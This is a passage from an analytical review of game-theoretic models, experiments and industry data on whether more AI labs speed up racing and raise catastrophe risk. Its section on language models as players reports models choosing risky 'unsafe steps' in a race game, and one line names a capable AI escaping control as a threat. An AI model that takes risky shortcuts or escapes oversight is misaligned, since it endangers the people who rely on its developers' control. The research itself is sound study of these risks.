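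A player that is more careful than the most reckless one gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer, so in equilibrium all players are equally reckless. A player that then becomes slightly more reckless bears the whole increase in risk. Polborn stresses that this loss does not shrink as more players join: "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". The gain does shrink, because a small advantage is less likely to be enough against many rivals. It is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three, 0.19 for four and 0.16 for five.

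Let R be the value of winning divided by the loss that a player who survives without winning would suffer in a catastrophe. In an example where risk rises in proportion to recklessness, the chance of a catastrophe is

1 / (1 + [N²/(N − 1)] × (1 + R/N)/(αR)).

If R is 0.1 and α is 3, the chance is 6.7% with two players, 6.1% with three, 5.2% with four and 4.5% with five. If α is 30, which makes strength much more decisive, the chance falls from 42% with two players to 32% with five. A lone developer takes no risk, so the chance is highest with two competitors and falls slightly with each additional one.

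### The assumption that reverses the sign

Polborn's players and Gan's labs compete for a prize in almost the same way. The gain that a lab in Gan's model gets from improving its odds is

κ × (N − 1)/N² × Π/(B + Π/N).

The corresponding term in Polborn's model is

α × (N − 1)/N² × R/(1 + R/N).

The dependence on the number of competitors is the same if R is read as Π/B. The two models disagree because their competitors take different shares of the danger into account. In Gan's main version, a lab counts only 1/N of the danger from its own speed, so each newcomer makes speeding up seem less dangerous. In Polborn's model, a player that goes further than the others counts all of the danger from doing so, however many others there are. Gan's version with a fixed danger per lab falls between the two. Each lab counts a constant fraction, so a fourth lab makes the others more careful, as in Polborn's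 model, but the dangers from each lab add up.

The size of the prize matters as well. Polborn's proof implies that when there are already N competitors, one more reduces the gain from racing if

R < N² − N − 1.

The right-hand side is 1 for the third competitor, 5 for the fourth and 11 for the fifth. Gan sets the prize at three times B, which is above 1 but below 5, so the hurdle peaks at three labs when each lab carries a fixed danger. By the same rule, a fifth lab would make the others slow down unless leadership were worth more than 11 times everything else they could lose.

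If labs have nothing to lose except their share of the prize, more competitors always encourage racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, only the most advanced firm creates danger, as in Polborn's model, but a firm's payoff is just its share of the market. With two firms, neither will go beyond about 3.5 units of development, provided they can see each other stop. Extending the example to more firms raises this limit to about 3.9 with three and 4.1 with four, because a firm with a smaller share has less to lose in a catastrophe and more customers to gain.

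A newcomer may also reduce what the existing labs have to lose. Gan gives every lab the same B regardless of how many there are, so the industry's total value grows with each entry. If a fourth lab instead takes a quarter of what three labs had before, the hurdle in the version with a fixed danger per lab rises from 8.3% to 9.2%. It fell to 8.0% when the newcomer brought a full B of its own. An entrant that takes its rivals' everyday business can make them more reckless, even if the prize for winning has not changed.

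Two features of Polborn's model weaken its reassuring result. First, complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium, since no player can reduce the danger alone. The result applies to the safest equilibrium, which players may not reach. Second, the player who most wants to win sets the level of risk for all, so an unusually determined entrant can raise the risk even when a typical one would lower it. In the example with α at 3, adding a fifth player with an R of 0.2 to four players with an R of 0.1 raises the chance of a catastrophe from 5.2% to 8.5%. Adding a fifth player with an R of 0.1 would lower it to 4.5%.

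### What the models hold fixed

The models give different answers largely because "adding a lab" means something different in each.

| Model | What the new lab brings | Whose danger counts | Effect on speed or recklessness | Effect on total danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Its own capability | The winner's | Usually more skimping on safety | Usually up |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No new resources | Rises as firms spend less on safety | Total speed up | Up |
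| Gan, main version | Its own computing power | The average of all labs | Faster, until labs reach the limit | Up, until labs reach the limit |
| Gan, fixed danger per lab | Its own computing power and danger | The sum of all labs | Slower after the third lab | Up |
| Polborn | Its own technology | The most reckless player's | Less reckless after the second player, if R is at most 1 | Down after the second player, if R is at most 1 |

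The right way to combine the danger from each lab depends on the kind of catastrophe. If the main threat is that the most capable AI escapes control, the leader's choices matter most, and another lab behind it adds little danger directly. If any lab near the frontier could make a fatal mistake, the dangers add up. Averaging them, as Gan's main version does, is harder to justify for a lab that arrives with its own chips and runs its own experiments. This gives less reason to expect a fourth or fifth lab to speed up the others through this channel, but no less reason to expect it to increase the total danger.

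Gan and Polborn keep the prize the same regardless of the number of labs, but in the models of competition and profits discussed earlier, another firm often makes leadership less valuable. If a fourth lab reduced the prize in Gan's main version by about 37%, the hurdle would be the same as with three labs, and the race would be no faster.

The source of the newcomer's computing power matters just as much. Suppose that in Gan's main version a fourth lab gets its chips from the other three, so that each has a quarter less than before. The labs would still put 95% of their computing power into research, but the takeoff would last about 16 months, compared with 18 for three labs and 14.6 if the fourth had brought its own chips. A fifth lab sharing the same chips would lengthen the takeoff to about 17 months, because every lab would already be putting the maximum share into research and could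 not make up for having fewer chips by serving fewer customers.

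## Models of one AI lab slowing, stopping or publishing its findings

In these models, if one AI lab holds back, its rivals may speed up to take advantage, carry on as before, or slow down because they have less to fear. Their response depends largely on how many labs there are and how soon rivals can see that it has held back.

### How rivals respond to one slower lab

In Gan's model, labs compete for a prize Π, and each surviving lab keeps something worth B even if it doesn't win. Suppose N labs go at the same pace and one slows down slightly. The others slow down too only if

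Π/B > N(N − 2).

The rivals speed up if the prize is below a threshold, which is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four.

When one lab slows, each rival's chance p of winning the prize rises. A rival's gain from going slightly faster, as a proportion of what it already expects to own, varies with

Πp(1 − p) / (B + Πp).

With three or more labs, a higher p raises the numerator of this fraction, because a head start changes the odds most in an even contest. It also raises the denominator, because the rival expects to own more and would lose all of it in a catastrophe. With two labs, the contest is already even, so a higher p only makes the rival more cautious, and it always slows.

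Gan's inputs put three labs exactly at the threshold, so a small cut by one lab has no effect on the others, but a large cut slows them. The table gives Gan's results, with takeoff periods calculated from the model's formula. The last column shows the danger if a rule held every lab to the same research share as the restrained lab.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Rivals' takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the rule binds all labs |
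|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 months | 57% | 6% |

If one of three labs almost stops, the other two finish only about two months later than they otherwise would. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, about 14 of which would come from the lab's own restraint even if its rivals ignored it. One lab's restraint achieves 27% to 30% of what the common rule would, slightly less than the lab's share of the industry.

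Two months is also a better guide to the delay from a lab's departure than the nearly ten months in the main version of Gan's model, because most of that longer delay comes from averaging the danger across labs. When each lab carries a fixed danger, the other two labs take about as long if the third leaves as they do if it almost stops. Both cases assume that the other two do not get the third lab's chips.

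A common speed limit would slow the race much more than one lab acting alone, but labs would not keep to it voluntarily. If all three promised to go at the slowest pace in the table, each could still improve its odds of winning by going faster. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It calls for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

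### When a promise of caution spreads

According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to investing more in safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off.

Suppose, for example, that two equally large labs divide their resources between speed and safety. A lab's chance of finishing first is its share of the resources both labs put into speed. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the share of its own resources the winner put into safety. Winning safely is worth 1, and every other outcome is worth 0. Each lab then puts a third of its resources into speed and has an expected payoff of 0.333.

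If one lab commits to 28%, the other's best choice is about 32%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 33% to 30%. The committed lab's payoff rises to 0.337 and its rival's to 0.363, so each would rather have the other make the commitment. The commitment has to be binding, because once the rival has slowed down, the first lab would do best to go back to 33%.

When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too, but each responds much less in a larger field. With two labs, the rival slows by about a quarter as much as the first lab. With four, each of the other three slows by only about a twentieth as much.

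A government could sponsor a project whose purpose is safety rather than speed, and its caution may be easier to believe than a company's promise. But the project would also add a competitor, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant helps only in some environments. They also argue that labs have a self-interested reason to ask for regulation, because an industry-wide rule relieves each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

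### Stopping where the rival can see it

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop. Each sees immediately when the other stops, and neither can restart. A firm that has stopped keeps selling what it has built, but it earns less as its rival advances. Only the more advanced technology creates danger, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

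A firm that advances a little further raises its future profits by some percentage but risks losing all of them. Early in the race, the percentage gain exceeds the risk, so each firm continues regardless of what the other does. Later, the risk exceeds the gain, and each firm would prefer to stop if the other did.

The race cannot go beyond the point where a firm would stop if its rival had equal technology and did not improve it further. Suppose both firms reach this point and one stops. The other sees that its rival is no longer improving its technology, so it stops too. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and each prefers that to continuing.

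In the model, the race continues at least until the point where a monopolist would stop. A rival's progress never reduces the percentage increase in profits that a firm gets from advancing, so the last firm still advancing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

In the market-share example that gave two firms a limit of about 3.5 units of progress, a monopolist would stop at about 1.9. The danger starts at 0.2 per unit and rises by about half with each further unit, so the chance of disaster along the way is 44% if development stops at 1.9 units and 78% if it stops at 3.5.

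Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for the upper limit works for any number of firms. The last firm left would stop at the limit. If two are left, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too. The same reasoning then applies to three firms, and so on up to the full group. The limit rises with more firms, and in the market-share example the chance of disaster along the way reaches 85% with three firms and 88% with four. In this model, one more competitor takes the technology further but doesn't change how fast each firm moves.

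A stop could have a different effect if the second most advanced firm also creates danger. Fudenberg and Koh consider this case in an earlier version of the paper. They conjecture that a firm that stops would make the race safer for its rival, which might then continue for longer.

In another version of the model, danger persists after everyone has stopped. Firms then consider only the danger that further progress would add, not the danger that already exists. If the existing danger is higher, they have less to protect, so they race for longer. If firms can restart, the threat of a renewed race can lead both to stop early, but similar threats can also keep them racing past the upper limit.

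### Late news and distrust

A firm that stops first takes a bigger risk if its rival is slow to learn that it has stopped. Until the rival finds out, it keeps advancing and taking the firm's business, and the danger continues.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, taking the unit of time as a year, disaster strikes after one year on average if either firm keeps racing. Each firm values racing forever at about 1.2 years of its current profits, and both firms stopping immediately at ten years of profits. Stopping first is worthwhile if the rival takes less than 15 years on average to notice. This is because safety is worth so much more than racing that a firm should stop even when the rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing before a disaster.

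If news takes longer than that, racing forever can be an equilibrium, although there are also equilibria in which the firms stop. If news travels faster, the firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first. When firms learn of each other's decisions quickly enough, waiting for the other to stop brings little benefit, so the expected overshoot beyond the upper limit is of about the same order as the detection delay.

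Distrust can prevent cooperation. Suppose, in the same example, that news takes two years on average to arrive and each firm thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop. Both firms race forever if each puts the chance that the other is rational below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms might either stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, no equilibrium has them racing forever with certainty. If each firm puts the chance at 50%, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4%.

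These thresholds are low because the danger is extreme. If a disaster took 20 months on average instead of 12, the formulas would imply that firms always race below 38%. Stopping would help less, so a firm would need more confidence that its rival would follow.

Faster news can also make cooperation harder. When each firm puts the chance that the other is rational at about 8%, rational firms can stop together if news takes more than 2.3 years on average. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race, because each loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If news takes less than seven months, a firm can risk stopping first because a rational rival would follow soon enough.

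### Slowing down instead of stopping

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Danger begins only when the more advanced firm passes the threshold, and it then grows or stays constant as that firm moves further past it. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing together along the threshold.

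Let α be the rate at which a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's full-speed progress lowers them. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. A firm that slows to the speed of safety progress reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)α if it slows alone, and by (1 − g)(α − β) if its rival slows too.

Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10% and g is one half, so that a firm loses 5% a year if both firms pace and 10% if it paces alone. If the danger from racing is equivalent to a constant risk below 5% a year, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above 10%, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of the state of the race is not.

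Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed, the two cutoffs would fall from 5% and 10% to 1% and 2%. More patient firms are also more willing to pace themselves.

A firm that tries to lead by example may lose little, even if its rival doesn't follow. In one example with a danger equivalent to 9% a year, a firm slightly ahead of its rival slows to the pace of safety progress until the rival catches up. If the rival then refuses to slow down and the firm has to resume racing, the firm's expected payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced throughout.

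Even when pacing succeeds, the follower races at full speed until it catches up, and then both firms slow down. So if a rival keeps racing after the leader has slowed, that does not prove the leader's restraint has failed. However, the leader does not wait if safety is too far behind.

Fudenberg and Koh solve this model only for two firms. If a third firm's progress also cost each rival 10% of its profits a year, three firms racing together would see no profit growth, so they would have more to gain from pacing together than two firms would. But a firm that paced alone would still give up 10% a year. Racing would remain an equilibrium at the same levels of danger, so adding a competitor would not by itself solve the problem of who moves first.

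Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because if a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. With the rates above, a 30% discount rate and a constant danger of 6% a year, pacing can be sustained only if the delay between developing and deploying a model is less than about ten months. If the danger is 9% a year, pacing can be sustained with delays of up to six years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release.

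### Publishing every finding

Publishing can also remove the reason to race. Gan works out an ideal case in which every lab immediately publishes all its findings about AI capabilities. Any lab's research then brings every lab's finish date forward equally, so no lab improves its chance of winning the prize. A lab's research also changes the danger and the finish date for the whole industry in the same proportion, so the lab weighs them as the industry would.

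The labs therefore choose the pace that is best for them jointly. With Gan's inputs, that pace leads to a 69-month takeoff, the same as a lone lab would choose. The takeoff would be 14 months shorter if only the contest for the prize ended.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal. Labs publish with a delay, which gives them a temporary head start. They also keep some research private, so they can still gain by speeding it up. And foreign rivals can use whatever labs publish, an effect the model leaves out.

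Gan's calculation also leaves out the most direct way publishing speeds up research. It assumes that progress depends on the average research effort per lab, so three labs that share everything advance no faster than one would alone at the same effort. If sharing let them avoid all duplication and fully combine their computing power, they could finish in 12.5 months at their original research share of 50%. Publishing would then speed up progress unless the labs cut their research substantially, and revenue from better models, which the calculation omits, would give them a reason not to make such cuts.

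Suppose that publishing safety findings made safety research 25% more productive at every lab. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their pace. But they would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, which would leave the chance at 66% and shorten the takeoff by about a month.

### Open models and the reward for being ahead

Releasing a model for anyone to use affects what competitors can charge, even if the developer keeps its methods private. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, an informal analysis, considers one company selling a closed model to identical customers. These customers will pay only for the closed model's advantage over the best free one, so a better open model reduces the revenue from training a closed one.

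A better open model may not change a company's incentive to upgrade its own. Suppose customers value the open model at $1 a day, the company's current model at $3 and a planned upgrade at $5. If the company can charge the difference between its model and the open one, the upgrade raises revenue per customer from $2 to $4 a day. If the open model improves to $2, the upgrade raises revenue from $1 to $3. The gain is $2 in both cases, because the better open model lowers revenue from the old product and the new one by the same amount.

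The incentive to upgrade falls only if the open model overtakes the company's current one. Suppose the company expects an open model worth $4 to appear halfway through a 100-day period. The upgrade is still worth an extra $2 a day for the first 50 days. After that, the company would earn nothing without the upgrade and $1 a day with it. The total gain per customer falls from $200 to $150.

Frontier labs also compete with one another. If customers see two closed models as interchangeable except for quality, the better one can charge only for its advantage over the other, and an open model that is worse than both has no effect on the price. An open model affects prices more when the closed models have different strengths, because each company has some customers for whom the open model is the best alternative to its own.

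The analysis also leaves out the possibility that open models make closed ones easier to train. This could make catching up cheaper and bring in competitors that would otherwise have stayed out, even though open models reduce the revenue they can expect.

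## Experiments with people, programmers and language models

In a laboratory, researchers can add a rival to a race and leave everything else unchanged, but few have done so. Most experiments use two players and vary the rewards or the distance between the players, so they test the theories behind the response ratio more often than the ratio itself.

### More rivals in the laboratory

Isaac and Reynolds (1988), in *Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model*, found that larger groups of subjects invested more in total in a simple patent race where everyone invested once, at the same time. Investment per person fell as the groups grew, according to a summary in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014). Together, these results put the response ratio between 0 and 1, as in Loury's race with several similar firms. The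 equilibrium calculation also predicted typical investment well. Because the subjects paid up front, the experiment doesn't test Lee and Wilde's prediction for running costs.

In a second experiment, reported in *Schumpeterian competition in experimental markets* (Isaac and Reynolds, 1992), sellers set prices and production as well as spending on research to cut their costs. Four sellers together did more research than a monopolist, and their prices followed falling costs much more quickly. This is evidence against the view that a monopoly is the better innovator, at least in that market. But the comparison was between one seller and four, and in most of the models the second seller has the largest effect, so the fourth may have added little.

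Aghion and colleagues cite a two-firm product market experiment by Sacco and Schmutzler in which research was lowest at intermediate levels of competition, the reverse of the inverted U. Sacco and Schmutzler defined competition as how similar the firms' products were.

### Followers who keep going

People who fall behind give up less easily than the models predict. In Daniel Zizzo's experiment on Harris and Vickers's staged race, a widening gap did not turn the race into a near-monopoly. Tied players invested more near the finish, as the theory predicts, but this may only be because players generally invested more as the race went on.

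Kassab and Xie tested a race much like the one described earlier with one or two steps per period. They paired 94 people in 470 races to 16 points for a prize worth 5 Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could buy zero, one or two points, and both players got an extra point if both invested. A follower at least two points behind should invest nothing, which lets the leader buy one point at a time.

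Followers instead bought between 0.8 and 1 point per round on average, and leaders bought about 1.5. These averages include rounds with a gap of one point, in which followers may invest under the theory, but those rounds are unlikely to explain all of the difference from the prediction. Players who started ahead still won about 95% of the time. An entrant with little chance of winning can therefore matter more than the theory predicts, because it may keep investing when it would do better to quit.

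The extra points also show how a weak competitor could speed up progress through spillovers. A leader who starts with 2 points and buys one per round needs 14 rounds to finish alone, but only 7 if the follower also buys one per round. Kassab and Xie found that players invested more after a round with a spillover, but this is partly because spillovers occurred only between players who were already investing.

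Leads lasted longer in races with no fixed end. In *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010), players competed for a series of prizes over an indefinite period. Most races drifted towards an entrenched leader whatever the rules, although in theory small rule changes decide whether the players keep competing or one of them takes a permanent lead.

Investment was highest when the players were close together in the race. In the working-paper version, Breitmoser and colleagues attribute this mainly to players who were trying to earn money but made mistakes, more often when a mistake cost them little. They find little sign that it was caused by players disliking losing to a rival. This makes the result somewhat more relevant to companies, whose managers may not feel the same way about losing as students do.

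### Tougher competition between two players

The 2014 experiment by Aghion and colleagues, published in a journal in 2018, tests the step-by-step model behind the inverted U. The subjects, mostly students in Zurich, formed pairs in which one player at a time could buy a chance of moving up a technological step. A 20% chance cost 24 points and a 40% chance cost 96. A leader earned 200 points a round and a laggard earned nothing, but laggards got a free additional 30% chance of catching up.

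The level of competition determined what tied players earned. Without competition, they split the leader's profit and got 100 points each, and with full competition they got nothing. Each of the 86 subjects in the main experiment played under both conditions. The researchers randomly assigned starting positions and compared only first-round choices, because later positions depend on what players have already done. Some sessions had long games, with a 10% chance of ending after each round, and others had short games, with an 80% chance.

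| Starting position | Length of game | Effect of full competition on the chance players bought |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Long | Up 10 percentage points (35%) |
| Level | Short | Up 6 points (28%) |
| One step behind | Long | Down 6 points (20%) |
| One step behind | Short | Down 11 points (42%) |

Level players tried harder to escape competition, and laggards had less reason to catch up, as the model predicts. The discouraging effect on laggards was nearly twice as large in short games. In longer games, a laggard has more time to overtake the leader and can still hope to earn the leader's profit, even if drawing level earns nothing.

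Another 118 subjects played in pairs for 50 rounds at three levels of competition, with each pair starting tied. Pairs spent less time tied as competition increased, but the average highest step reached by the leading player rose from 11.7 without competition to 12.2 with intermediate competition and 13.5 with full competition. Innovation therefore increased with competition across all three levels, whereas an inverted U would have it eventually fall. One possible reason is that leaders in this version could keep innovating, which the simple model rules out.

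The experiment always had two players, so its results concern how hard firms compete, not how many there are. If another AI lab mainly pushes down prices among equally advanced labs, the experiment suggests that those labs will do more research to get ahead. It does not show how labs would react to one more lab that might get ahead first.

### The average entry and the best one

Programming and design contests bear more directly on the question, because the number and strength of rivals vary and the contestants do real work. They also separate the effect on the average entry from the effect on the best entry, which are easy to confuse. Another contestant can discourage the others, which makes the average entry worse, and still improve the best entry by adding one more attempt.

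Suppose each entry's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The best of four entries scores 80 on average, and the best of five scores 83.3. If adding a fifth contestant makes every entry 3% worse, the average entry falls from 50 to 48.5, but the best entry still improves from 80 to 80.8. Now suppose the task is more predictable and quality ranges only from 80 to 100. The best of four then scores 96 on average. A fifth entry would raise that to 96.7 if nobody reacted, but with the same 3% loss it falls to 93.8.

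In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) studied 9,661 software contests and found that more competitors reduced effort but raised the chance that somebody would find an exceptional solution. The loss of effort mattered more on more predictable problems. On uncertain problems, additional competitors reduced effort less, and the best result improved because the extra attempts mattered more.

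The average can also hide opposite reactions among competitors of different skill. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill Levels in Rank-Order Tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2016) studied 2,775 contestants in 755 programming contests. Contestants were assigned at random, so stronger programmers could not choose smaller fields. Most contestants did worse when they faced more competitors, but the most skilled did better. If frontier labs resemble the best programmers, a newcomer could speed up the leaders while discouraging labs further back. That would raise the ratio for progress at the frontier even if the industry's average effort fell.

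Competition also affects what people try. In *Creativity Under Fire*, Gross (2020) measured the originality of entries in commercial logo contests by comparing the images. Without serious competition, successful designers tended to adjust their earlier work. Some competition made them try new ideas, but heavy competition made them stop working on the contest. The number of competitors alone doesn't show how heavy the competition is, because one strong rival lowers a designer's chances much more than several weak ones do.

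For an AI lab, adjusting earlier work would mean scaling up an existing method or making it more efficient. A close rival might push the lab towards a less certain method, which could slow its next model but improve the chance of a larger advance later. The comparison with logo designers is limited because a designer can enter another contest the same day, while a lab that gives up loses most of what it has built.

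### A race between safe and unsafe steps

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies in a race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

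If both players chose safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end got another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could then have a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

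The table shows one player's expected earnings in a race of nine rounds.

| Choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One unsafe step against a player who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A player who takes just one unsafe step beats a rival who takes none, and earns many points even at the highest risk. That step also cuts the rival's earnings from 59 points to about 9. Each player is therefore strongly tempted to be slightly less careful than the other, and has strong reason to fear that the other will do the same.

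After the first round, players chose the unsafe step 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference between them. They added the 10% group later, and it had a different mix of nationalities. Once they controlled for players' characteristics, that group's choices no longer differed reliably from those of the others. Players' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices.

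The best predictor of whether a player would take an unsafe step was what the other player had just done. In the simplest analysis that includes past choices, the odds of an unsafe step were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe step as after a safe one. A player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe after a rival's safe step would have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that this is an association, because both players' choices depend on everything that has happened in the race.

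The evidence that players take risks to catch up, the effect in the paper's title, is weaker than the evidence that they imitate a rival's risks. When both players had chosen safe in the last round, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them correspondingly. That result is only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The estimates show the opposite pattern for players who had just taken an unsafe step themselves, with those further ahead more likely to choose unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had found nothing.

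Because every race had two players, the experiment cannot show the effect of adding a third. It also had no version without a rival, so part of the unsafe play may reflect only the higher payment for unsafe steps in each round. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas in the AI race models everyone shares the risk of catastrophe. Finally, dice decided when the race ended, so unsafe steps took players further but could not make the race end sooner.

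### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the same game with seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe steps ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 took unsafe steps 33% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but made its choices in a different order. People behaved in many ways, while most models kept to a few patterns.

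They also ran races with three, four and five companies, using the two small OpenAI models. Each model played against copies of itself, with ten races for each number of companies at each risk level. The table gives the share of unsafe steps, averaged across the three risk levels. The two-company figures come from separate runs.

| Model | Two companies | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
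| GPT-5-nano | 14% | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 55% | 84% | 87% | 84% |

As the number of companies rose from three to five, neither model became steadily more or less careful. GPT-5.4-nano's jump between two companies and three is large, but Pham and colleagues did not run a matching two-company version, so a difference in setup may explain it.

Adding companies also changed the payments. If every company chose safe, each earned 1 point per round in a race of two, a third of a point in a race of three and nothing in a race of four, and each lost 0.2 points per round in a race of five. Each company's share of a tied prize also fell, from 50 points with two companies to 20 with five, which made breaking the tie more valuable. Even a clear change in behavior would therefore have had several possible causes besides the number of rivals.

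Without any special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84% to 87% of the time in every position. Instructions had much larger effects than position. Describing a company's executive as the most willing to take risks instead of the least raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

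It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison might do better, but Pham and colleagues did not give them that test. The results are some evidence of how these models respond to a particular prompt, but poor evidence of how the people who run AI companies would respond to another competitor.

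### What carries over to AI labs

The payments in these games were small. The Zurich subjects earned about $45 to $50 for an hour and a half, and the winner's prize in the AI race game was about the price of a coffee. A player who misjudges the odds loses little, whereas a lab may commit billions of dollars to computing power after months of analysis. Small stakes probably make choices noisier, so the direction of players' reactions is more likely to carry over to labs than the size.

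Short games may exaggerate how much competition discourages a laggard. In the Zurich experiment, full competition cut laggards' investment by 42% in short games but by only 20% in long ones. An AI lab that expects to compete for years should behave more like the players in long games, if its investors are equally patient.

Fixed prizes remove one of the main ways a newcomer could slow research. Another programmer doesn't reduce the winner's prize, so a contest can show how people react to worse odds of winning but not how they react to the fall in profits in Marshall and Parra's model. Contestants also use their own time and computers, so a newcomer can't slow them down by hiring their staff or buying the chips they need.

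The contests provide the best evidence on the value of independent attempts. They suggest that one more lab helps most when nobody knows which approach will work, and least when progress mainly requires more effort on a known method. The experiments provide much less evidence about danger. None of them involves several human teams taking risks that could ruin them all, so none of them tests Gan's and Polborn's opposite predictions about whether a fourth lab would make the other three more careful.

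## Evidence from other industries and from science

Outside laboratory experiments, companies don't get their rivals at random, so economists have to separate the effect of rivals on research from the effect of research on the number of rivals. Counting rivals is also difficult when companies sell all over the world, so most studies that compare industries treat low profit margins as a sign of competition. These studies can show how firms behave when they earn less, but adding a competitor also changes other things. A few industries, such as computer processors and disk drives, have so few firms that economists can count them and estimate the effect of adding or removing one.

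### British patents and profit margins

Aghion and colleagues tested their theory of the inverted U with data on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. They included companies with names beginning with A to L and all those with large research programs, but dropped any with missing data or large mergers. They sorted the companies into 17 industries, which gave 354 observations, each for one industry in one year.

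They measured innovation by the average number of US patents that an industry's firms applied for, giving a patent more weight if later patents cited it. To measure competition, they took each firm's operating profit, subtracted an estimated cost of capital and divided the result by sales. They then averaged these margins across the industry and subtracted the average from 1 to get an index of competition. An industry with an average margin of 5% has an index of 0.95, and one that makes no profit after the cost of capital has an index of 1.

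This index measures competition by profit margins, not by the number of rivals. If two of five firms leave after a price war and the other three keep selling at low margins, the index stays high. If a sixth firm joins an industry with plenty of customers, margins may hardly change. AI labs that spent more than they earned would score above 1, the value for perfect competition, however few of them there were.

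The fitted curve peaks at a margin of 5.3%. At margins of 3% or 7.6%, it predicts about 10% fewer patents than at the peak, and at 1% about 31% fewer. These figures come mainly from changes within each industry over time, because the analysis removes permanent differences between industries and changes that affect all of them in the same year.

Innovation can also change competition. A successful invention may raise a firm's margin, which lowers the competition index and makes competition look worse for innovation than it is. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked for changes in competition that had little to do with invention. The British competition authority intervened in brewing in 1986 and in razor blades in 1990, the government privatized steel in 1987, and the European single market reduced trade barriers from 1988, more in some industries than in others.

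They first predicted each industry's level of competition from these reforms and some other variables. They then added the unpredicted part to the patent equation as a control, so that the estimated effect of competition depends on the predicted part. The curve barely changed, and its peak moved from a margin of 5.3% to 6%.

However, only 11 of the 36 variables behind this correction represent British reforms, according to a doctoral thesis by Correa (2011). The other 25 are statistics such as productivity and imports for the same industries in the United States and France.

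The data also fit two other predictions of the inverted-U model. Firms differed more in productivity in more competitive industries, and the curve was higher and steeper in industries where firms were closer in productivity. Both results support the idea that firms with similar productivity innovate to escape competition, but they are based on the same index of competition, so they don't show how firms respond to an additional rival.

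### The same data, four different shapes

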